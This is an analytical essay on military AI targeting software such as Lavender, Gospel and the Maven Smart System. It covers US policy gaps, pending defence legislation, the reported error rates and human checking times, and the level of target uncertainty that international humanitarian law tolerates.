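Researchers at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, argue in *Defining Autonomy* that the US government should treat the "kill chain" (the software that combines sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike) as a weapon system, separate from the drone or missile that delivers the force. To adopt this idea, the Pentagon would only have to widen the term "weapon system", which its policy already uses. It would not have to accept any theory about means and methods of warfare. The proposal is a better fit for software that decides than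 for software that recommends, so software that gives a human analyst a list of targets could still fall outside it.

The Department of Defense has a separate policy for autonomy, *DoDD 3000.09* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09. It governs the design, testing and use of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon systems, including guided munitions that can select targets automatically. Commanders and operators must be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and some of these weapons need approval from senior officials. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) notes that the policy does not ban autonomous weapons, contrary to a number of news reports.

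A standalone target recommendation system is not a weapon system in this sense, so the directive does not cover it. The Pentagon's main public assurance about AI helps explain why. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told senators in 2026 that "AI is not making lethal decisions," according to a CNN report on the KTVZ website. Software that leaves the decision to a person would need no special control if the only danger were a machine that decides to kill. But the software can also recommend a false positive, and whether the person catches it depends on factors the directive doesn't regulate for such software, including how long he has to check the recommendation.

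### What states have disclosed

The public accounts described here cover procedures and general positions but not the results of reviews. None identifies a target recommendation system that has been through a legal review in Britain, Israel or the United States.

This silence is poor evidence that no reviews took place, because even a government that reviews its software thoroughly has reasons to keep the results secret. The UK Ministry of Defence explains that reviews deal with classified material about how weapons perform and that national security will always limit openness. An army that published a review of its targeting software would have to describe what data the software uses and when it fails, and an enemy could exploit both.

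Even if a government must keep some details secret, such as the threshold or the data, it could disclose that it has reviewed a system, who reviewed it and whether the approval came with conditions. The British decisions not to review some items show that at least one ministry keeps such records, both for items it reviewed and for items it did not.

The Pentagon has been "largely unforthcoming" even about how it applies its autonomy directive and which weapons have gone through the process, according to DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026). Congress receives somewhat more information because it has required a yearly report on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons until the end of 2029, as the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* explains. But a system that only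 recommends targets is not an autonomous weapon, so the Pentagon can leave it out of the report.

On 12 June 2026 the Democratic senator Ruben Gallego wrote to Hegseth with six questions about plans to rewrite the directive. Gallego (2026) asked how the new version would prevent "friendly fire" caused by autonomous weapons or by the recommendations of AI decision-support systems, and which civilian-harm staff were working on the risks from both. His question about safeguards for civilians in countries that host American forces covered only autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons.

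*Questions for Congress* (Hathaway, Pushkin and Strawn, 2026), published on 2 November, sets out what legislators should ask defence officials about the use of AI for targeting and the protections against civilian harm. Public debate in the United States is thus still about what safeguards exist, though according to a book by the journalist Katrina Manson, American forces have used the Maven Smart System, the Pentagon's main AI targeting platform, in targeting since at least 2019.

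### American safeguards outside weapons review

Even if lawyers don't review a target recommendation system as a weapon, other policies may still limit the harm it does. In the United States, several of these policies have become weaker or less certain since early 2025.

The most relevant programme is civilian harm mitigation and response. Its staff help commanders understand where civilians are, plan ways to avoid harming them, investigate incidents and pass on the lessons. A targeting program's errors are more likely to be found if someone investigates strikes that went wrong and traces the cause back to its target list. Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026) describes how the government has drastically reduced the resources for this work since early 2025, though the policies formally remain in force.

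Congress has protected part of the programme by writing it into law. The administration wanted to close the Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, which develops training and doctrine, but an unnamed defence official told Air & Space Forces Magazine that Congress would first have to repeal the requirement for it (*Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?*). That requirement does not guarantee that the office has enough investigators.

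Testing may also lose resources. The Pentagon's 2027 budget request would cut funding by two-thirds for the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, whose office checks whether equipment works under realistic conditions, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). Weapons reviewers rarely run tests themselves and depend on what test offices send them, so the cut would weaken legal review of any software whose lawfulness depends on its error rate.

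General US AI policy has moved towards faster deployment. On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed a memorandum on AI in national security, *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (White House, 2026), which replaced the Biden-era National Security Memorandum-25 and the guidance issued under it. Trump told agencies to remove "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" and gave the Pentagon 90 days to update Directive 3000.09, which it must then review every year.

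The memorandum does require agencies to ensure that AI systems are reliable, controllable and lawful in their operation, and commanders remain accountable. It also gave the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies 120 days to submit standard methods for testing AI used in national security. These methods would help a reviewer if they measured how often a system flags civilians, but the memorandum leaves their content to the agencies. It mentions civilian harm only in its opening section, as something AI can help to minimise.

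The 90-day deadline passed on 3 September 2026, and it is unclear whether the Pentagon met it. The Congressional Research Service notes that the Pentagon must by law notify the defence committees in Congress within 30 days of any change to the directive and give its reasons. That law does not itself require the Pentagon to give the public a copy.

Suppliers might also have imposed limits through their contracts, but the Pentagon has moved to prevent this. In early 2026 it adopted a policy requiring vendors to accept "any lawful use" of their AI models, the Arms Control Association reports. When the AI company Anthropic refused to drop its safeguards against use in fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance, the Pentagon designated it a supply chain risk. June's memorandum also requires agencies to make sure that no company can disable or restrict a system the forces depend on.

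A reasonable argument for this policy is that elected governments, not companies, should decide how armies fight. But if a contract permits every lawful use, someone in the government has to determine which uses are lawful. Weapons reviews do this for new weapons, though American policy may not assign anyone to do it for target recommendation software before the first strike.

### The defence bills for 2027

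Congress could close part of this gap through the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence policy law. By mid-October 2026, the full House had passed its version and the Senate Armed Services Committee had approved the Senate's, according to *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026). Negotiators from both chambers normally agree on a joint text, which usually comes to a vote in December or January.

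The House version deals with recommendation software more directly. It would make the Pentagon extend Directive 3000.09 to AI systems "intended to support, recommend, or materially influence operational decisions" about using force. Its examples include target development, weaponeering (matching munitions to targets) and engagement recommendation, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*. Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a think tank, told the magazine that this would be a "big change". Lavender would fall within such a definition whether or not it counts as a weapon.

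The revised directive would have to cover testing, training, human responsibility and the ability to trace how a decision was made. It would also have to sort systems into categories with different limits on their use. But the House leaves the content of these rules to the Pentagon, so the directive could be strict or lenient and still comply.

The Senate committee would write more of the rules into law. Section 1647 of its bill covers autonomous weapons and military AI used in targeting. Officials would have to review a system's design for human oversight and for risks to "nontargets", review it again before fielding, and update the legal review. Systems would have to keep records of the data and logic behind target selection. Those records would help with the problem Blanchard and Bruun raised, that nobody may be able to reconstruct a decision when software was used early in the process.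 Operators would learn to question and override the software's output, and the Pentagon would have to keep a repository of failures.

The updated legal review matters most for software that only recommends. If it survives the negotiations and applies to all the AI that the section covers, the statute would require American lawyers to examine targeting software, whether or not they consider it a weapon system. That would go further than anything the United States now accepts under international law.

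Other parts of section 1647 fit such software badly. The central requirement is that commanders keep "ultimate human responsibility", which the bill defines partly as the ability to supervise, intervene in or terminate "the use of force by the system". A target recommendation system uses no force, so the power to stop it from using force does not help an officer. The officer needs to be able to find out when a name on the system's list is wrong.

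Several senators had introduced bills of their own in May and June, and some of their provisions would come closer to that need. Just Security compares six of them:

- **Adam Schiff's bill** would require tests in settings with a realistic civilian presence, as well as assessments of how people and software work together. Operators would have to judge whether the output complies with American and international law.
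- **Kirsten Gillibrand's bill** would send uncertain or anomalous outputs to a person for additional review.
- **Elissa Slotkin's bill** would let the defence secretary waive its ban on autonomous weapons that kill without appropriate human judgement, but only if the system's error rate was no higher than that of human operators doing similar work.
- **Mark Kelly and Tom Cotton's bill** would make the Pentagon study when AI improves or degrades the performance of the people who use it.

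Slotkin's standard is the most interesting of these for a weapons reviewer because it can be measured. But it applies only to a waiver for autonomous weapons, which the Senate committee left out when it adopted the prohibition. A comparison with human error would arguably be just as useful for a recommendation system, if testers compared precision on the same population.

A later bipartisan proposal shows that the debate still centres on autonomous weapons. Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026) describes a bill that would write human oversight into federal law, with an exemption for missile defence. Representative Don Beyer, a supporter of the bill, said that no machine should have the power to decide to kill a human being on its own. An officer could meet that standard by approving a machine's list of targets after only a glance at each name.

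None of the six bills systematically requires an assessment of the harm a particular AI system may cause civilians. Just Security criticises them for focusing on the final decision to use force, when software may have influenced the choice of target much earlier. The bills also set no minimum for the time or information a person must have to check a recommendation. An operator who has to validate hundreds of recommendations in a day could comply with every provision on human control and still have no real chance of identifying civilians among the recommended targets.

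## What is known about errors and checking times in systems already used in war?

Armies have published almost nothing about how often their targeting software is wrong or how long a person spends examining each recommendation before accepting or rejecting it (the checking time). The available figures come mostly from anonymous soldiers, retired commanders and one journalist's book. They cover Israeli operations in Gaza and American operations in Somalia, Syria and Iran, with much more detail on the Israeli operations.

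### Lavender

Abraham's *'Lavender'* (2024) gave the first public account of how the Israeli army used the Lavender system in the war that followed the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023. It appeared in +972 Magazine, an Israeli-Palestinian news site, in April 2024, and the AI Incident Database's *'Lavender'* (2024) reprints a long extract in English. Abraham interviewed six Israeli intelligence officers who had worked with AI-generated targets during the war. He does not name them, so outsiders can compare their accounts with each other but not with the army's records.

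The officers said that Lavender drew on surveillance of most of Gaza's 2.3 million residents and scored nearly all of them from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to be militants. It learned the characteristics of known members of the armed wings of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad, then searched for the same characteristics in everyone else. At its peak it marked about 37,000 people, most of them suspected junior militants.

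That number changed all the time depending on where the army "set the bar", according to an officer whom Abraham calls B., who also said that the army attacked at a lower threshold on days when targets ran out. The lower threshold added police officers and civil defence workers to the targets. Another source, who had worked with the data science team, said the training examples of "Hamas operatives" included employees of the Internal Security Ministry whom he did not consider militants. He thought this made the system more likely to pick out civilians with similar communication patterns.

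The best-known accuracy figure comes from the army's own test of Lavender. About two weeks into the war, according to the officers, intelligence staff manually checked a random sample of several hundred people the system had marked and judged 90% of them correctly marked. The army then allowed officers to adopt the lists without asking why Lavender had marked someone or looking at the underlying intelligence.

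This figure is a precision, the share of flagged targets that are correct, and a random sample of several hundred is large enough to estimate it fairly closely. If it held for the whole list, Lavender marked about 3,700 people in error. Abraham is less clear about what counted as correct. He describes the test in one place as measuring affiliation with Hamas and in another as measuring membership of its military wing. These are very different in law because Hamas also ran Gaza's civil administration. A tester who looked only for affiliation would have counted a ministry clerk as correctly flagged.

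The testers presumably also relied on the army's own files. If a file attributed a phone to the wrong man, they could have made the same mistake as the system and recorded a match. The result applies only to the threshold in use when they drew the sample, and the army later lowered that threshold on some days. Nobody outside the army has published a check of the sample or the testers' criteria.

For junior suspects, the remaining check was whether the target was a man. The armed wings had no women in their ranks, so the army assumed that a woman on the list was a mistake. B. said he spent about 20 seconds on each target and checked dozens a day, since it doesn't take long to tell a man's voice from a woman's. If he heard a man, he had permission to bomb, subject to an examination of collateral damage. B. described his contribution as "zero added value" apart from the stamp of approval.

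Checking 60 targets at 20 seconds each takes 20 minutes, so the number of targets doesn't explain why B. checked each so briefly, unless other work on them filled the rest of his shift. He said officers did more checking at first and stopped the extra checks once they trusted the system. Another officer defended the practice, saying that verifying a senior commander was worth an intelligence officer's time but verifying a junior militant was not, and that the army was willing to accept the errors.

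The check could catch a woman whom Lavender had wrongly marked as a militant, but not a civilian man. B. said that in most of the mistakes, a militant had given his phone to his son, his older brother or "just a random man", and the army bombed that person at home. The officers also mentioned mistakes involving militants' relatives, people with the same name and nickname as a militant, and people using a phone that had once belonged to a militant.

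The officers disagree about how long this went on. One, E., said the mass bombing of junior suspects lasted only a week or two and that the army stopped mainly to save munitions. Another said the army put everyone Lavender had marked into its tracking programs a few weeks later, when its brigades entered Gaza. If E. is right, the bombing was ending about when the army approved automatic use of the lists. The officers may have served in different units or remembered the dates differently. Either way, multiplying the 10% error rate by the number of strikes would not give a reliable count of people killed by mistake.

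The army used two other programs alongside Lavender. Gospel (Habsora in Hebrew) proposes buildings as targets. The other program, Where's Daddy?, tracked people on a list and alerted an officer when they appeared to enter their family homes, which the army then bombed. Lavender's 90% accuracy figure does not cover tracking errors, because the army could be right about a man's membership and wrong about where he was. Abraham reports that on several occasions the target was not in the house when the bomb hit it, because officers had not verified his location in real time.

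### The Israeli military's reply

The IDF rejects most of this account. It answered journalists in April 2024 and published a fuller statement, IDF (2024), on 18 June. The statement, last updated on 19 October 2026, covers Gospel and Lavender but does not mention Where's Daddy?

| Point | Officers who spoke to Abraham | The IDF |
|---|---|---|
| What Lavender is | A program that scores nearly everyone in Gaza as a possible militant | A database that organises and cross-references existing intelligence |
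| Status of the list | Officers had to treat a marked name almost as an order | Not a list of confirmed operatives; a person's inclusion is never enough to make him a target |
| Human check | About 20 seconds to confirm that a junior suspect was male | An analyst must assess each target independently and an authorised officer must approve it |
| Errors | About 10%, which the army knew in advance | The tools reduce the risk of errors; no rate given |
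| Expected civilian harm | Limits fixed in advance for whole classes of target | An individual assessment for every strike |

The evidence supports the officers' account of what Lavender is. In its April reply to the Guardian, the IDF denied using any AI system that "tries to predict whether a person is a terrorist". But in a 2023 lecture at Tel Aviv University, the head of the data science and AI centre at Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, had described a system that rated people by how closely they resembled known militants. "We rank the results and determine the threshold," he said, adding that people make the final decisions. He did not name the system, which the army had used in Gaza in May 2021, but his description closely fits Lavender.

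Both accounts of the human check could be true. The IDF describes what its rules require, and the officers describe what they did during a few weeks in 2023. The rules can require an independent examination while commanders under pressure count 20 seconds as one. The IDF's statement gives no figures for how long analysts spend on each proposal or how many they reject. Publishing those figures would help settle the matter without disclosing what data the software uses.

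### Later accounts from Israel

The most useful later evidence is Dwoskin (2024), *Israel Built An ‘AI Factory’ For War. It Unleashed It In Gaza*, an investigation published by The Washington Post on 29 December 2024. Dwoskin interviewed more than a dozen people familiar with the systems, and the newspaper obtained documents.

According to the Post, vetting a recommendation from Gospel or Lavender could take from three minutes to five hours. Even three minutes is nine times B.'s 20 seconds. The two figures may not conflict, since the Post's range covers buildings as well as people and probably includes reading a file, while B. was timing a single question about junior suspects. One of the newspaper's sources also said that at certain times the only corroboration required was that the target was male. This supports Abraham's account, though the same person may have spoken to both publications.

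The Post reported that soldiers needed two pieces of human-derived intelligence to validate a prediction from Lavender before the war, and that the army cut this to one when the war began. An intelligence officer said that in the Gaza division, poorly trained soldiers sometimes attacked people with no corroboration. Another person thought halving the work was acceptable in a war but objected that "then they sometimes cut all the work."

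This change may matter more to a weapons reviewer than any of the reported times. A legal opinion written in the summer of 2023 would have described a system whose predictions two human sources had to confirm. By November, that opinion could have been out of date even if no one had changed the code.

The Washington Post also reports a rare comparison with human performance, an internal audit that found one language-processing tool less accurate than a human officer would have been. Former military leaders said some of the Arabic systems failed to understand key slang. The sources gave no percentages, and a language tool supplies evidence for a target rather than proposing one. Its errors could still reach senior commanders. Former officials said that reports to those commanders did not indicate whether a finding came from an algorithm or a person, so a commander could not have known when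 to be suspicious.

The IDF told the newspaper that its tools had, "if anything", reduced collateral damage and made the human-led process more accurate. It has not published the error rate with the tools or the rate without them, and both are needed to test that claim.

Later work has added more testimony and argument than measurement. Human Rights Watch (2024) found that four digital tools used in Gaza relied on faulty data and inexact approximations. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, concludes that the army's use of AI has been more about speed than accuracy. CNA's *Israel army rejects testimonies in film about AI-powered killing in Gaza* (2026) reports that in September 2026 the makers of the Israeli film *NAZA* presented conversations with 24 anonymous military and intelligence whistleblowers, and that the army rejected their testimony.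 Some of the 24 may already have spoken to Abraham or the Post, so the number of independent witnesses is uncertain.

Two broader criticisms appeared that autumn. In *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system*, Constanze Kurz (2026) interviewed the researchers Taylor Kate Woodcock and Rainer Rehak about an analysis which found that Lavender violates international humanitarian law. In *Israel's leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible*, Ben Daniel (2026) argues that AI made mass bombardment look like thousands of legally defensible decisions. His argument concerns the purpose of the lists as much as their accuracy, so if he is right, a more precise classifier would not have solved the main problem.

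One set of figures came from outside the army. Associated Press reporters reviewed internal company information and found that the Israeli military's use of AI from Microsoft and OpenAI reached nearly 200 times its pre-war level in March 2024, according to Fortune (2025). This measures how much computing the military bought. It doesn't measure errors, and it doesn't by itself show how much of the computing went into choosing targets.

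### How quickly the targets came

Claims about speed are easier to find than claims about accuracy. Aviv Kohavi, who had just retired as the Israeli army's chief of staff, said in 2023 that analysts used to produce 50 new targets a year in Gaza and that the machine generated 100 a day. Reporters often repeat this comparison, but it is his description of output and doesn't show how many of the 100 an analyst would have accepted after a full examination.

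On 2 November 2023 the IDF announced that Gospel had helped it bomb 12,000 targets in Gaza, or about 440 a day over 27 days. At Kohavi's rate, Gospel would have generated only 2,700 new targets in that time, so either it had become much faster or most of the 12,000 came from the bank of targets that analysts had built up over the years. The Washington Post reports that the army used that bank first and turned to Gospel when the bank ran low. "Helped" may therefore mean anything from finding a building to updating an old entry.

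Brumfiel (2023), in *Israel is using an AI system to find targets in Gaza*, reported that Israeli forces had struck more than 22,000 targets by mid-December. This total includes all targets, however they were found. The Israeli historian Adam Raz calculated a rate of roughly two targets a minute at the height of the bombing. Over a full day, that rate would give 2,880 targets, more than six times the daily average implied by the IDF's own announcement, so it can only describe short peaks.

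Outsiders can use satellite images to check whether buildings were destroyed, but they can't tell which of those buildings a program had proposed as targets. The figures don't include checking times either. The Post's sources said about 300 soldiers worked around the clock in the target factory. Without knowing how many of them vetted proposals, nobody can convert the daily totals into minutes per target.

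### Project Maven and the Maven Smart System

The American programme has two parts, Project Maven and the Maven Smart System. Project Maven began as a Pentagon effort to develop computer vision, software that finds people, vehicles and other objects in images and video. Contractors trained its models on footage from drones and other sensors, and the military then ran the models on live feeds. The company Palantir supplies the Maven Smart System, the platform on which staff see the results. It combines drone, radar, satellite and text data in one display to speed up decisions about targets. Google was the Pentagon's first technology partner but withdrew in 2018 after protests about its involvement, according to *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026).

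The only field accuracy figures in this account describe software from around 2017. Katrina Manson reports in her book *Project Maven* that the first generation of models had a detection accuracy below 30% in new terrain with uncertain conditions, and at times below 10%. Her figures appear in Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026), a news site's summary of Shabibi's analysis. They are no guide to what the current system can do, because computer vision has improved enormously since that software was built.

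Even as a record of past performance, the figures are hard to interpret. "Detection accuracy" could mean the share of real vehicles that the model found or the share of its detections that were real vehicles. A model that missed 70% of vehicles would hinder the side using it. If 70% of its detections were wrong, it could endanger civilians if somebody acted on them. The figures also don't include a score for human analysts watching the same footage.

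American statements about speed mostly describe aspirations. The Pentagon's 2023 AI strategy named "fast, precise and resilient kill chains" as a goal, and its 2026 strategy calls for an "AI-first" force. In 2026 the deputy defence secretary wrote to Pentagon leaders that the Maven Smart System would become a programme of record, which secures its place across the armed forces. A Palantir spokesperson told Airwars and The Intercept that Maven's technology was critical to protecting civilians in war. The military's performance data would be the obvious evidence for this claim, but outsiders do not have it.

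### Somalia before and after Maven

Lacking official data, Shabibi (2026) compared civilian harm before and after the software arrived. Airwars, which records civilian casualties, published the analysis on 18 November 2026 with the news site The Intercept, where it was titled *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*.

According to Manson, Maven reached Baledogle, an airbase in Somalia used by American special forces, in December 2017. American forces had by then been fighting the armed group Al-Shabaab in the country for over a decade. Shabibi compared the strikes that Airwars attributes to US forces in the two years before that month with those in the two years after it. Bot Mutiny gives the results, and the last row of this table is derived from them.

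| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
| Strikes with reports of civilians killed or injured | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |
| Minimum civilian deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |

Most of the increase in deaths reflects the increase in strikes. If each strike had killed as many civilians on average as before, 153 strikes would have killed about 60. The larger number of strikes therefore accounts for about 35 of the 54 additional deaths, and more harm per strike accounts for about 19. The increase in harm per strike is weak evidence of anything, because one in seven of 64 strikes is only about nine. A few more or fewer incidents in either period would change the comparison, and a difference this large could easily arise by chance.

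The increase in strikes is consistent with Maven's aims, which included finding more targets and attacking them sooner. Software that leads to more strikes can increase civilian deaths even if it is no less accurate than the analysts it helps. But the increase in strikes also had an obvious political cause. In 2017 the Trump administration declared parts of Somalia an "area of active hostilities". The Nation's *Death From Above* explains that US forces could then attack anyone they deemed a member of Al-Shabaab, whereas previously the person also had to present a threat to the United States. The change also meant that fewer agencies had to vet an attack beforehand.

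Shabibi acknowledges this and lists further changes. Strikes in the area had previously required near certainty that the target was present and that no civilians would be harmed. The administration relaxed that standard, moved strike approval further down the chain of command and relied more on private contractors. A before-and-after comparison cannot separate the effect of Maven from the effects of these changes. The rules also changed several months before Maven was introduced, so the looser rules were already in force for part of the "before" period.

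Strikes were rising before Maven arrived. A January 2018 count on Airwars' *Civilian Casualties* page, originally by the Bureau of Investigative Journalism, found at least 161 American strikes in Yemen and Somalia in Trump's first year, more than triple the previous year's number. Maven was in Somalia for only the last few weeks of that year. The count combines the two countries, so it doesn't show how much of the rise occurred in Somalia.

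The casualty data are also somewhat uncertain. In 2020 Airwars estimated that US actions in Somalia had killed between 71 and 139 civilians since 2007. The two periods in the new analysis alone add up to at least 104, well above the old lower bound for the whole campaign. Airwars may have found more cases since, or Shabibi may have included allegations with weaker support. The official figure is much less reliable. The Intercept's *New Data Shows the U.S. Military Is Severely Undercounting Civilian Casualties* (2020) reported that US Africa Command admitted to two deaths. The Airwars numbers at least come from an organisation outside the force, unlike the Israeli figures.

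A better study would compare strikes that used Maven with strikes that did not, under the same rules of engagement. But the Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used AI, and Shabibi calls it "nigh impossible" to establish AI's role in enough cases to draw significant conclusions. He finds no evidence that Maven reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. This is a fair answer to people who claim it did, but the same data do not show that it made targeting less accurate.

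### The vehicle at Barisha

One better-documented strike took place in October 2019, during an American special forces raid on the compound of Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State, near the Syrian village of Barisha. About 300 metres away, two friends were driving a man named Barakat home after a day's work at an olive press. Most American surveillance was focused on the compound. According to Shabibi, who draws on Manson's book, Maven detected a vehicle that the human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack.

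The attack killed Barakat's friends, Khaled Mustafa Qurmo and Khaled Abdel Majid Qurmo. Barakat told the American broadcaster NPR that it blew off his right arm and partly disabled his left hand. The US military rejected his claim of civilian harm. The Pentagon opened a second review after NPR investigated, but never released the results. Maven's part in the raid became public only in 2026, seven years after NPR's audience heard the story.

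If this account is right, Maven correctly detected a vehicle, as its developers had designed it to do. A test of detection accuracy would count the detection at Barisha as a success, even if everyone in the vehicle was a civilian. If the military made a mistake, it was in judging that the vehicle was an enemy one, which the commander did quickly during a raid. How long he had and what else he knew about the vehicle are not public.

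### Iran, Minab and the Washington hearing

Much less is known about AI in the American strikes on Iran in 2026. US warships fired Tomahawk missiles in Operation Epic Fury on 28 February. A strike during the campaign hit a school in Minab and killed people, and it has since become a standard example in arguments about AI targeting.

There seems to be no public official finding that software proposed the school as a target. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth has said that AI does not make lethal decisions, but that does not settle whether it made a recommendation. News reports have connected the strike with AI, and by late March Military Times was asking what the strike meant for the Pentagon's AI targeting plans, but such coverage is not evidence that AI caused the strike.

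The rest is inference. American forces have used the Maven Smart System in targeting for years, so staff may well have handled targets in Iran on it. Even if they handled the school on it, the mistake could have come from a model that misread an image, an outdated database entry, or an analyst. The platform would display all three in much the same way, so investigators would need the targeting record to tell them apart. A legal review of the software's detection models would probably find only the model's error.

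On 16 September 2026 the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a body of the US House of Representatives, held a hearing on military AI and human rights. Oliverio (2026), in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, reports that the witnesses were more worried about people approving recommendations they cannot assess than about machines that fire on their own. Anna Mysyshyn, a Ukrainian researcher on AI governance, said that "the approval button alone does not demonstrate the control." She told the commission that AI had shortened decisions in Ukraine from hours to minutes, and that the person making the final decision often lacks the information, time or ability to challenge the system.

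Joseph Chapa, a former officer who studies military ethics, wanted policymakers to consider not only how autonomous a system is, but also whether it relies on statistical inference, how it fails in a particular environment, and whether anyone can audit its decisions afterwards. He warned that small changes in the input to statistical systems can produce very different outputs. Amanda Klasing of Amnesty International USA added that when AI compresses the process leading to a strike, it becomes hard to determine whether a human exercised any judgement.

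This was expert testimony about risks. Mysyshyn's "hours to minutes" is a description, not a measurement, and it covers the whole decision, of which checking a recommendation is only a part. Still, her point applies directly to the accounts from Gaza, where B. had to approve recommendations but, by his own description, contributed nothing useful by doing so.

### The missing comparison

None of these cases shows how often the same force would have attacked the wrong people without the software. Lavender's 10% error rate can't be compared with that of analysts working by hand in October 2023, who would also have made mistakes, because nobody has published how many. B. said he trusted a statistical mechanism much more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days before. He may have been right, and so may the IDF in claiming that its tools reduce errors, but testing either claim requires a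 human error rate for similar targets under similar pressure.

The army's older procedure does not provide a baseline error rate, because it did a different job. In earlier wars, officers spent a long time establishing that each of a few dozen people was a senior commander, where he lived and when he was at home. They probably made few mistakes, but that is little evidence of how they would have done with tens of thousands of junior suspects whom Israel had not routinely tracked. The army could have learned something by having different analysts run the several hundred names in its sample through the old and new procedures, but no public account mentions such a test.

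Even a fair comparison of error rates would not account for the number of attacks. Without Lavender, the army might not have bombed junior suspects in their homes at all, since it did not know who most of them were. In that case, the software added to the number of civilians killed. Alternatively, the army might have bombed whole districts with less information about who was in them, in which case the software may have reduced the number. Which is closer to the truth depends on what Israeli commanders would have ordered in the autumn of 2023 with a much shorter list of suspects, and a record of the software's performance doesn't show that.

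At Barisha, the human observers had missed the vehicle, so without Maven the commander would probably not have attacked it when he did. But one strike is not enough to calculate an error rate, and the Pentagon has not disclosed how many other vehicles Maven picked out that human observers had missed, or who was in them.

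## What error rate can the law of targeting tolerate?

A hypothetical example is the easiest way to see how a system's errors relate to the law.

Suppose an army screens 1,000,000 people, of whom 30,000 are fighters and the rest civilians. Its system finds 90% of the fighters and wrongly flags 1% of the civilians. The list then contains 27,000 fighters and 9,700 civilians, so its precision is about 74%. The next two rows of the table change one number at a time.

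| Hypothetical case | Fighters flagged | Civilians flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30,000 fighters, 1% of civilians flagged | 27,000 | 9,700 | about 74% |
| 30,000 fighters, 0.3% of civilians flagged | 27,000 | 2,910 | about 90% |
| 10,000 fighters, 0.3% of civilians flagged | 9,000 | 2,970 | about 75% |

Cutting the share of civilians wrongly flagged from 1% to 0.3% raises precision to about 90%. In the last row, the army keeps this better system, but only 10,000 of the million people are fighters. The number of civilians on the list hardly changes, while the number of fighters falls by two-thirds, so precision drops to about 75%. This could happen to an army that is winning, because precision falls as fighters die, surrender or leave the city, even if the software stays the same.

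The software therefore has no single error rate of its own. The system in the second row wrongly flags only 0.3% of civilians, but one name in ten on its list is wrong. The second figure matters more to somebody deciding whether to attack a person on the list, and the army can calculate it only if it knows roughly how many fighters there are.

### How much doubt the law allows

Additional Protocol I deals with mistakes about targets by requiring attackers to do everything feasible to verify a target (Article 57) and by setting out what they must do if they are still in doubt (Articles 50 and 52).

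States usually take "feasible" to mean practicable or practically possible, considering both humanitarian and military needs. Wolf (2025), in *Applying Precautions in Target Verification with AI Decision Support Systems*, treats a precaution as feasible when its benefit to civilians outweighs its military burden, such as delay or extra staff. Most rules of IHL don't allow this weighing. For example, a state can't justify a deliberate attack on a civilian house by arguing that sparing it would have been too great a military burden.

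Lawyers judge a commander by what a reasonable person in the same position would have done with the same information. Blank (2025), in *The Law of Armed Conflict*, quotes Austria's declaration that the test is the information "actually available at the time of the decision". The British version refers to information from all sources that is "reasonably available". Blank argues that forces that have lost their satellites and drones must still verify targets with whatever they have left. The British wording also creates a difficulty for an army that has plenty of information. If its own testers have found that a quarter of the names on a list are wrong, that result is arguably available to the commander, and it would be a weak defence to say that nobody had passed it on.

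Under Article 50, a person whose status is in doubt "shall be considered to be a civilian". Article 52 requires attackers, when in doubt, to presume that an object normally dedicated to civilian purposes, such as a house or school, is not in military use. If even slight doubt triggered these rules, they would forbid attacking anyone in the hypothetical example, because each person on even the best list has a one in ten chance of being a civilian.

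Schmitt and Schauss (2019), in *Uncertainty in the Law of Targeting*, reject the reading that any doubt rules out an attack, because states have always attacked some targets despite doubt. They found that the Protocol's drafters debated the wording but never settled how much doubt is too much. Britain applies the Protocol's rule on doubt only in cases of "substantial doubt" and adds that it does not override a commander's duty to protect his troops. A group of experts on air and missile warfare set the threshold at the amount of doubt that would make a reasonable attacker hold back. American forces in Afghanistan and Iraq had to have "reasonable certainty" that a target was legitimate.

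All of these formulas depend on the situation. The ICRC said in 2009 guidance that the required certainty should reflect the available intelligence, the urgency of the decision, and the harm that a mistake would do to the attacking force or to protected people. On those criteria, a soldier under fire may act on much weaker evidence than an officer planning to bomb a man at home. The officer usually has time to gather more information, and waiting seldom endangers his own troops. Target recommendation systems mostly support planned strikes like the officer's, so the more lenient statements about split-second choices in combat are a poor guide to them.

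### The American wording since 2023

From 2015 the Pentagon's Law of War Manual stated that "no presumption of civilian status exists for persons or objects". The Pentagon reversed this in July 2023, and commanders now "must presume that persons or objects are protected" from attack unless the information available at the time indicates that they are military objectives. Caroline Krass, then the Pentagon's general counsel, called this a legal duty in *Department of Defense Issues Update to DoD Law of War Manual* (2023), a post on the Lieber Institute's blog, Articles of War. She added that the law does not stop commanders from making timely decisions in good faith.

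In *2023 DoD Manual Revision* (Articles of War, 2023), Hitoshi Nasu and Sean Watts, law professors at West Point, criticised the change. They point out that the Protocol protects a person only "in case of doubt", whereas the manual makes civilian status the starting point for everyone. They also expect the change to cause hesitation in combat. They note that the drafters of Article 50 deliberately replaced "presumed" with "considered" to avoid confusion with the more formal presumption about prisoners of war.

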